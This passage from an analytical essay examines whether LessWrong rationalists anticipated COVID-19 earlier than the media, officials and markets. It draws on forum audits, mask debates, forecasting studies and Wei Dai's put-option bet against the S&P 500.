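A LessWrong user called DirectedEvolution later searched the *Times* archive to see whether "Seeing the Smoke" had been ahead of the media. The search found 85 articles mentioning the virus in the first week of February, 85 in the second, 65 in the third, and 108 in the five days up to 27 February. Only two from the first week seemed important in hindsight: the 2 February article on the likely pandemic, and one on whether people without symptoms could spread the virus. Most of the others that week were about individual cases, cancelled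 events and human drama. In the second week, a psychologist advised readers to trust the experts instead of trying to think more carefully. A reader could have learned almost everything Falkovich said from the *Times*, but would have had to pick out a few articles from hundreds.

### The audits of LessWrong

DirectedEvolution also counted LessWrong's own posts and found only six about the virus by 20 February. One of those was Barnett's, which was on the EA Forum, and another was about washing hands. After 27 February the forum gained four or five a day, and the total soon reached nearly 200. DirectedEvolution concluded that LessWrong had lagged the stock market by about a week, and found this embarrassing for a community that talks constantly about catastrophic risks. Another user thought the site had been about as good an alarm bell as "having lunch conversations with Chinese-American coworkers".

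Yarrow Bouchard reached a harsher verdict, calling the LessWrong community's story about itself "a complete myth". The argument appeared in *Yarrow's Quick takes*, a running page of short posts, on 13 December 2025, and in full within two days as *Did LessWrong call covid-19 early*. Bouchard compared the dates of LessWrong's oldest posts on the virus with the news. The first post, by a self-described prepper, was cautious and recommended vitamins. Really worried posts appeared only in the last days of February and the first week of March, when shoppers were already stockpiling and governors were starting to declare emergencies.

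The dates are largely right, but the search was too narrow to support that conclusion. It covered only posts on one website, so it missed Barnett on the EA Forum, Hanson on his own blog and Dai in a comment thread. A commenter, Linch, brought up Barnett's post and an even earlier prediction by Fisher on Metaculus. Bouchard replied that any large group would contain a few such examples. Linch asked why the same objection didn't apply to a single *New York Times* article. Linch thought the rationalists had been slower than people in Taiwan, including the general public, but not slower than officials or the public in the US and Europe.

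Defenders also argued that posts are the wrong thing to count. One LessWrong user had started preparing early but saw no need to announce it, because the evidence was public and anyone could draw the same conclusion. This user mostly discussed the virus in private, and one conversation prompted a friend to prepare and then help others. According to another account, some rationalists decided before any lockdown whom they wanted to be locked down with. DirectedEvolution doubted that private preparation could explain the sudden jump in posting. Even if it does, those who prepared quietly may have been early but did little for the forum's other readers.

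Some of those readers benefited. An emergency department worker in Australia said that LessWrong had consistently been two or three days ahead of their hospital's management. The worker read a post advising people to stock up while their manager was still telling staff to calm people down, and the manager's position changed within days. The worker also said that Slate Star Codex had recommended widespread mask use a week before their local health district did. This is one person's recollection, but it fairly compares two sources of advice that the person was following at the same time. A lead of two or three days is useful in an epidemic, though much shorter than the months that Falkovich later claimed.

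### Dominic Cummings and UK policy

Cummings was the most consequential reader of "Seeing the Smoke", which he named as one of the things that had changed his mind. Byrnes took this as evidence that the essay contained something not already obvious to people at the top of the British government.

Bouchard doubted the story, partly because Cummings has since made wild claims about the pandemic and called for some of Fauci's associates to be jailed. The timing also counts against it, because the government did not advise people to avoid non-essential contact until 16 March, 18 days after Falkovich's post, and announced a lockdown on 23 March. By 14 March, 229 scientists had signed an open letter calling for tougher measures, and behavioural scientists had published another questioning the government's reasons for waiting. Bouchard suggested that mainstream experts may have had more influence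 than bloggers.

But according to the BBC, the 229 signatories included no leading experts on the spread of disease. Their fields ranged from mathematics to genetics, so they were partly outsiders too. Cummings could also have changed his mind early in March and needed two weeks to persuade everyone else. His account is decent evidence that the essay influenced him, but weak evidence that it changed the policy, because other people were also trying to change it.

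### Masks and other advice

Masks are the rationalists' best case on advice. In early 2020 the CDC and the WHO told the public not to wear them. Alexander suspected that officials were lying to save supplies for hospitals, but then found that the CDC had been giving the same advice for about ten years. He blamed a medical habit of treating "not proven in good randomised trials" as "doesn't work". Few good trials existed, partly because it would be unethical to expose people to a disease without masks. Alexander thought an 80% chance that masks worked would easily have justified wearing them, since they cost so little.

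That is a strong argument, but Alexander didn't make it until weeks after he had discouraged most of his readers from wearing masks. Other outsiders were at least as important. Zeynep Tufekci, a sociologist, was by Alexander's account the first mainstream media figure to say that masks probably helped. In Czechia, a grassroots campaign for homemade masks got the country wearing them within about a week. The writer Petr Ludwig, who had no connection to LessWrong, then promoted the idea abroad. The mask dispute is good evidence that outsiders can sometimes beat health authorities, but weaker evidence that rationalists had any special advantage.

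In a podcast interview recorded in mid-April 2020, Lewis described much of the discussion among effective altruists, a group that overlaps heavily with the rationalists, as a "miasma of obnoxious stupidity". They were rediscovering points from epidemiology textbooks, such as allowing for patients who have not yet died when estimating a death rate. Many had attacked the British government for trying to slow the epidemic instead of suppressing it. Lewis had read the papers released by SAGE, the government's scientific advisory group, and thought its members had been weeks ahead of the amateurs in working out what mattered. When the critics turned out to be right, he compared them to a stopped clock, which is right only by chance.

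One of those critics replied that Lewis couldn't have known how they had reasoned. The critic had followed outbreaks around the world obsessively, made rough adjustments for age and testing, and said publicly before 16 March that the government was wrong. The critic admitted to having also suspected, on very little evidence, that the government's scientists had made a specific mistake about cruise ship data. The critic added that, according to the UK's public inquiry, SAGE had only assessed policies that politicians put to it, and that nobody had seriously considered a lockdown until very late. If so, SAGE's members could have understood the epidemic better than the amateurs while the government still chose a worse policy.

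Lewis was also wary of cloth masks. He cited a randomised trial in which health workers with cloth masks did worse than the control group, although many in that group wore medical masks, which made the result hard to interpret. He leaned slightly towards medical masks for the public. A reader later objected that anyone who had trusted Lewis would have been more likely to catch COVID, because cloth masks turned out to be better than nothing. Bouchard answered, correctly, that a good outcome doesn't prove a decision was sensible at the time. But cloth masks were cheap, and Lewis's caution resembles the habit Alexander was criticising.

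Both sides also gave bad advice about surfaces. Health authorities told people to wash their hands and groceries, while the WHO was slow to accept that the virus spread through the air. Some rationalists devised their own ways to sterilise groceries, and effective altruists put copper tape on surfaces in their buildings. Lewis guessed that the amateurs had corrected themselves sooner than most of public health, but more than five years after the interview he thought it very hard to score the two sides fairly.

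Rationalists were slower to ease their precautions than to adopt them. Jan Kulveit, who worked on a project called Epidemic Forecasting, thought the community had been right about masks very early. But in a later account of the community's failures, he wrote that many members were slow to relax as estimates of the death rate improved, and kept avoiding fairly safe outdoor activities even after they were fully vaccinated. He also saw people take their distrust of institutions too far, dismissing everything from the US Food and Drug Administration, including research summaries that were often good.

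### Studies of expert and lay forecasts

For *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (2021), Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public, almost all of them between 7 and 12 April 2020. Everyone made four predictions for the end of the year. The table gives each group's median answer, with a separate column for the quarter of the public who did best on a numeracy test.

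| Prediction for the end of 2020 | Experts | Most numerate public | All public | Best later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 30,000 | 25,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 |
| UK infections | 4 million | 800,000 | 250,000 | 6.4 million |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 30 | 50 | 4.55 |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 30 | 40 | 11.8 |

The experts were closer to the truth on every question, though only slightly closer than the most numerate members of the public on UK deaths. All three groups were overconfident. For each of the four questions, people also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the truth, so an average of three ranges per person should have contained it. The average was 1.8 for the experts, 0.7 for the numerate public and 0.5 for the public as a whole.

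The study counted statisticians, modellers and clinicians as experts, and only 19 of the 140 were epidemiologists. Recchia and colleagues recruited the experts through social media, so they may not have been typical. The survey also took place in April, long after the warnings that made the rationalists' reputation. Its results are evidence against the idea that numeracy makes up for not knowing the subject. But the study did not test rationalists who had spent weeks reading about the virus, and they may differ from other numerate members of the public. A March 2020 survey of the British public, *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, similarly found that healthcare workers predicted better than other people, but that everyone underestimated what was coming.

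Practised forecasters may be an exception. Recchia and colleagues note that Metaculus users seem to have outpredicted disease-modelling specialists on several COVID questions. But the specialists came closer on US COVID deaths in 2020. In early May, their median forecast was 256,000 and the Metaculus users' was 197,000, while the CDC eventually counted about 380,000.

Later contests also had mixed results. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine had 93 experts and amateurs forecast British cases and deaths over 13 weeks in 2021. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* summarises the results of that study and a similar one in Germany and Poland. The combined human forecasts tended to beat mathematical models on cases but lost to a combination of models on deaths. The same was true when the researchers counted only self-declared experts.

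Expertise helped less with questions about society than with questions about disease. The Living Library's *The limits of expert judgment* describes a large forecasting project in which social scientists predicted how society would change in the first year of the pandemic. They were generally no more accurate than the public, and often did worse than simple statistical models.

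## Do the warnings and Wei Dai's market bet count against deferring to others?

The stock market is especially hard for an outsider to beat, because professional traders make money by finding each other's mistakes. On 10 February 2020, Wei Dai bet about a tenth of their investments that the market would fall. Until then, Dai had owned only index funds, which track the market.

Dai bet using put options, which give the right to sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The options were on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies, with a fixed price of 3,000 and a date of 17 April. If the index stood at 2,700 that day, each option would pay the difference, 300. If it stood at 3,000 or higher, the options would pay nothing and Dai would lose the whole stake. Dai could also sell them early at the market price. The index closed at a record of almost 3,390 on 19 February, so it would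 have to drop by more than 11% in two months for the options to pay out.

The options at one point lost 40% of their value, which confused Dai. Then shares began to fall. In the *Open & Welcome Thread*, Dai reported a gain of 125%, later 700%, and eventually 2,600%, along with 5,200% on a second batch of puts with a lower fixed price. A rescue by the US government and the Federal Reserve then pushed shares back up. Dai had paid more attention to epidemiology than to economic policy and sold too few of the puts, losing about 80% of the paper profits. Dai still finished with about ten times the original stake.

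### What a 1-in-8 chance can prove

When the gain reached 700%, Dai concluded that market prices on 10 February had implied less than a 1-in-8 chance of things getting as bad as they had since become. For Dai, at least, this was "a final nail in the coffin" of the efficient-market hypothesis.

The arithmetic is sound. An option's fair price is its average payout across all possible outcomes. Suppose an option costs $1 and has a 1-in-4 chance of reaching $8. A buyer who plans to sell at $8 will receive at least $2 on average, so $1 is too low. For $1 to be fair, the chance of reaching $8 can be at most 1 in 8. This limit applies to reaching $8 at any time before the option expires, so it doesn't matter that Dai did the calculation on a good day. Investors also tend to pay extra for puts, as people do for insurance, which makes the implied chance even lower. By the same reasoning, the chances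 of reaching the two peaks, at 27 and 53 times the stake, were at most 1 in 27 and 1 in 53.

But these limits apply to the chance that the option would rise, not to the chance of a pandemic. Traders could have expected a pandemic and still thought that shares would hold up. Dai later suggested that they might have thought so because shares had not dropped much during the closest parallel, the 1918 flu, when wartime censors played down the disease and kept workers going to their factories. Traders had little other evidence of how a pandemic would affect shares. Economists who checked next-day newspaper reports on 1,143 large daily moves in US shares since 1900 found that the papers blamed none of the moves before 2020 on a pandemic.

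Even so, a bet with a 1-in-8 chance of paying off can win by luck. If an insightful trader's bets of this kind pay off half the time and an ordinary trader's pay off one time in eight, the insightful trader is four times as likely to win. Somebody who had given Dai a 1% chance of having such insight should therefore raise it to about 4% after his win.

That calculation ignores the selection effect. If rationalists had made twenty unrelated bets, each with a 1-in-8 chance of paying off, the chance of at least one paying off would have been 1 − (7/8)^20, or 93%. With a 1-in-10 chance for each bet, based on the final tenfold return, it would have been 88%. People would have heard about the winner. Twenty is only an illustration, because nobody knows how many such bets rationalists made. Other rationalists also profited from the crash, but that adds little evidence because all their bets depended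 on the same event.

When a sceptic on Twitter raised this problem, Dai agreed that other people would be right to discount the evidence, since they had more reason to suspect selection bias. Dai knew that the bet was not a lone success picked from many failures, and so had good reason to be more impressed by it than anyone else.

Dai also listed ways the trade had been lucky. Puts had been unusually cheap, apparently because traders had grown used to central banks rescuing the market, and Dai hadn't known this. Russia refused to join Saudi Arabia in cutting oil production, which hurt shares further. The CDC bungled its test kits and US regulators delayed independent testing, which made containment nearly impossible. Dai had also lived in China, and Dai's father was born in Wuhan. A commenter objected that this last item was knowledge, not luck. That seems right, but other rationalists couldn't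 get the same advantage by reasoning more carefully.

Dai's defenders pointed to a longer record. One said that Dai had earlier made similar returns on cryptocurrency and internet domain names, although Dai has since listed among their near misses not mining Bitcoin when it was first released and not selling a domain name when it was worth $500,000. In February 2026, Dai estimated that their portfolio had grown about ninefold in six years, or about 4.5-fold without the doubling from the COVID bet, while the S&P 500 had grown about 2.3-fold. Dai tried to reconstruct the full accounts and gave up, so nobody can tell how much risk Dai took to earn those returns. They are still better evidence of Dai's skill than a single bet, but they are weak evidence about rationalists in general.

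### Did traders make a mistake?

On 17 February, a week after Dai's purchase, Yudkowsky asked on Twitter how markets should react to the pandemic. Falkovich recalled that most people agreed markets should be panicking, but that most of them trusted the markets anyway. The business press had already raised the question. In the *Fortune* newsletter *No time for optimism* of 7 February, Meyer and Murray (2020) described traders as "whistling right past the coronavirus graveyard" after US shares hit record highs.

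Yudkowsky himself had begun to wonder by mid-March whether markets handle certain unusual events badly, according to an April Econlib post by Scott Sumner, the economist whose blog had helped persuade him about Japan. Yudkowsky also made some money by buying on 23 March, the day shares hit their lowest point.

In May 2020 a finance writer defended the efficient-market hypothesis on LessWrong. He pointed out that it has always allowed for winning trades, but it implies that people shouldn't expect to beat the market without some advantage over other traders. He gave the example of an Uncle George who buys Apple shares because he loves his new iPhone, then sees them do better than the market. George has made a good trade, but that's no reason to ask him for another. The writer also thought traders might have been right to wait, since Italy had only a handful of known cases on 20 February and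 earlier outbreaks such as SARS had come to little. Once the virus was clearly spreading outside Asia, prices fell within days.

Morningstar's *Almost nobody knew* similarly questions the claim that informed observers saw lockdowns coming by mid-February, since shareholders did not seem to be selling in anticipation of them.

The dates partly support the defence. By 28 February, the day after Falkovich published "Seeing the Smoke", the S&P 500 was already about 13% below its peak, so most rationalists reacted later than the market they were criticising. But Alexander argued that a fall of that size suggested only a mild inconvenience to the economy. By 23 March the index was 34% below its peak, so traders in February had underestimated how bad things would get.

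*Volatility markets underreacted to the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (Cheng, 2020) provides independent evidence that some prices rose too slowly. It studied futures on the VIX, an index of how much option traders expect share prices to swing over the next month. These futures are bets on the index's future level, and they normally cost more than a statistical forecast of the VIX would justify, because investors use them as insurance against a crash. But on 2 March, futures for 18 March were priced at 26, while a simple model using only the past behaviour of the VIX forecast just over 30. On 12 March the price was 58 and the forecast was 65. The futures settled at 70.

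Anyone running the model could have seen this at the time, without knowing anything about viruses. Cheng found a similar pattern in 2008, and calculated that a rule for trading on it would have earned 3.5% a month since 2004, after adjusting for risk and trading costs. That is hard to explain under the efficient-market hypothesis. But the people best placed to profit were those who study prices, not those who read about epidemics. The gap also opened only towards the end of February, so it doesn't show that Dai's puts were too cheap on the 10th.

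One LessWrong reader suggested that professionals may have been slow because a trader who sells over a virus has to explain the decision to a manager, and may lose more by being wrong than they would gain by being right. *Inadequate Equilibria* looks for this kind of bad incentive, though mostly outside markets. *Refactoring EMH* adds that small investors may have the advantage in rare events that require speed. Another reader objected that every professional trade requires somebody to think they know better than the market. If firms couldn't act on such judgements, amateurs would beat them much more often than they do.

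*Moontower #49*, an investment newsletter, explains why expert knowledge ought to reach prices anyway. Scientists who know a price is wrong can trade on it or persuade richer people to do so. Many leading epidemiologists expected a pandemic by early February, yet shares kept rising. It seems more likely that their knowledge was not enough to determine what shares were worth than that no trader listened to them. The epidemiologists disagreed about how deadly the pandemic would be, and much of the economic damage depended on how governments would respond.

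Even a clear win over the market wouldn't vindicate *Inadequate Equilibria*, which advises deferring to share prices, though less firmly for the market as a whole. If Dai's bet proved that careful amateurs can beat the S&P 500 using public information, it would mean the book recommends too much deference.

*The EMH is False*, a later LessWrong post, drew that stronger lesson and urged rationalists to bet more. Alex Free replied that it grossly underestimated the risk that the other party to a trade would fail to pay, and asked whether the cryptocurrency exchange FTX was really safer than a large investment bank. His warning was a good one, although people who had withdrawn their money before FTX collapsed in November 2022 kept their profits. Sumner was more cautious than the post. He believed in efficient markets "only a little bit" less than before, because he couldn't see how the market's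 mistake would help anyone spot the next one.

### Acting on a 10% risk

In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction*, Alexander takes the market's failure as a sign that prediction was hard for everybody. He therefore credits the successful outsiders with making better decisions rather than more accurate probability estimates.

Alexander had seen something similar in a survey about cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Frequent users of a forum on probabilistic reasoning, many of whom had paid to be frozen, gave it a 12% chance of working. A comparison group with no interest in cryonics gave it 15%. The comparison group seems to have reasoned that it probably wouldn't work and stopped there, while the forum users thought a 12% chance of a very long life was worth the money. Alexander thinks many journalists treated the virus the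 way the comparison group treated cryonics, hearing that a disaster was unlikely or unproven and telling their readers not to worry.

Suppose a household spends $100 on extra food but loses only $20 to waste and bother, because the family will eat most of it anyway. If a bad outbreak comes, having the food is worth $500. At a 10% risk, the expected benefit is $50, so the purchase makes sense, as it would at any risk above 4%. Over ten such scares, one of which turns out to be real, the household loses $200 and gains $500.

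Now suppose a city can close its schools and businesses at a cost of $1 billion, which would save $5 billion if the outbreak comes. Closing them is worthwhile only if the risk of an outbreak is above 20%. If only one scare in ten turns out to be a real outbreak, closing for all ten would cost $10 billion and save $5 billion. For expensive measures, then, the right decision can depend on whether the risk is 10% or 30%, and sensible decision-making can't replace a good forecast. Alexander thought that quarantines and social distancing would be worthwhile for a 10 or 20% chance of averting catastrophe. That may well be true for a disaster as large as COVID, but it depends on costs that he didn't estimate.

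His argument also can't explain Dai's profit. A household can gain from stocking up even if it agrees with everyone else about the risk. But an option's price already includes other traders' estimate of the risk, so a buyer who agrees with them should expect no profit. Dai must have had a better estimate than the market or been lucky.

Alexander's best example of good decision-making is Zeynep Tufekci, the sociologist who recommended masks early. In February 2020 she told readers that preparing for the virus was a civic duty. She had written much the same about Ebola in 2014, warning that global institutions were failing, that people didn't understand exponential growth, and that travel restrictions would not be enough if the disease broke out. She quoted a CDC projection that there could be a million cases by the end of the year, but there were about 30,000, almost all of them in three West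 African countries.

Alexander doesn't count this as a failed prediction, because Tufekci said only that Ebola might become a catastrophe, and warnings like hers may have helped to contain it. Both points are reasonable. Somebody who speaks up whenever the risk reaches 10% should expect to be wrong nine times out of ten, so one real disaster in two warnings is a very good record. But if false alarms never count against the person who raised them, a careful forecaster looks the same as somebody who predicts doom every year. A fair record would also count the burden each alarm placed on the people who acted on it.

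### Whom to defer to

People who favour deference can say that the mistake in early 2020 was deferring to officials and newspapers instead of domain experts. This is a strong reply, because somebody who followed Imperial College and read the *New York Times* of 2 February would have known enough to buy food well before the CDC told Americans to prepare, without disagreeing with any epidemiologist. Barak's *Experts shmexperts* (2020) shows that Imperial was also publicising early estimates of the death rate in the first half of February.

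Even the list of successful outsiders is weaker evidence against experts than it looks. Alexander repeats eight names that Aaronson had praised and says that only Greg Cochran was a domain expert. But Nicholas Christakis, who is also on the list, is a physician and sociologist who had studied how flu spreads through networks of friends.

In February, it was unclear which authority to follow. The CDC employs epidemiologists too. Superforecasters, who had earned their reputation by being right, thought rapid spread was very unlikely. On 5 February, Sumner noted that stock prices didn't seem to reflect the pandemic that experts were predicting. He had no strong opinion and kept his shares, which he later described as leaning towards the market. He was already deferring, so a rule to defer couldn't have helped him choose between the market and the experts.

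Inadequacy analysis may be more useful here than for overruling experts. False alarms hurt a health agency, so its silence is weaker evidence of safety than the silence of a research group that can publish a worrying estimate with little risk. But incentives are only a rough guide. Researchers can gain attention from frightening numbers, and the projection of a million Ebola cases came from a health agency, the CDC.

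Aaronson thought his mistake in January and February was not relying enough on individuals with good judgement. Following such people is sensible for somebody who already knows whom to trust, but it is much easier to identify them in late March, when everyone can see who was right.

Barnett's observation that many calm people had no model at all suggests a more practical check, which is to ask people how they reached their opinion. A commenter in the February thread complained that nobody who had told them to stop panicking had given any solid evidence. Asking requires no knowledge of virology, and it is compatible even with Lewis's strict form of modesty, since his toy model gives little extra weight to people who have copied their calm from one another. People who have a model can still be wrong, as Hanson's factor of a million shows, but there is good reason to give very little weight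 to reassurance from someone who has none. Aaronson's reply to his worried friend on 4 February would have failed the check, because he sent it two minutes after her email arrived and hadn't given the virus any thought until then.
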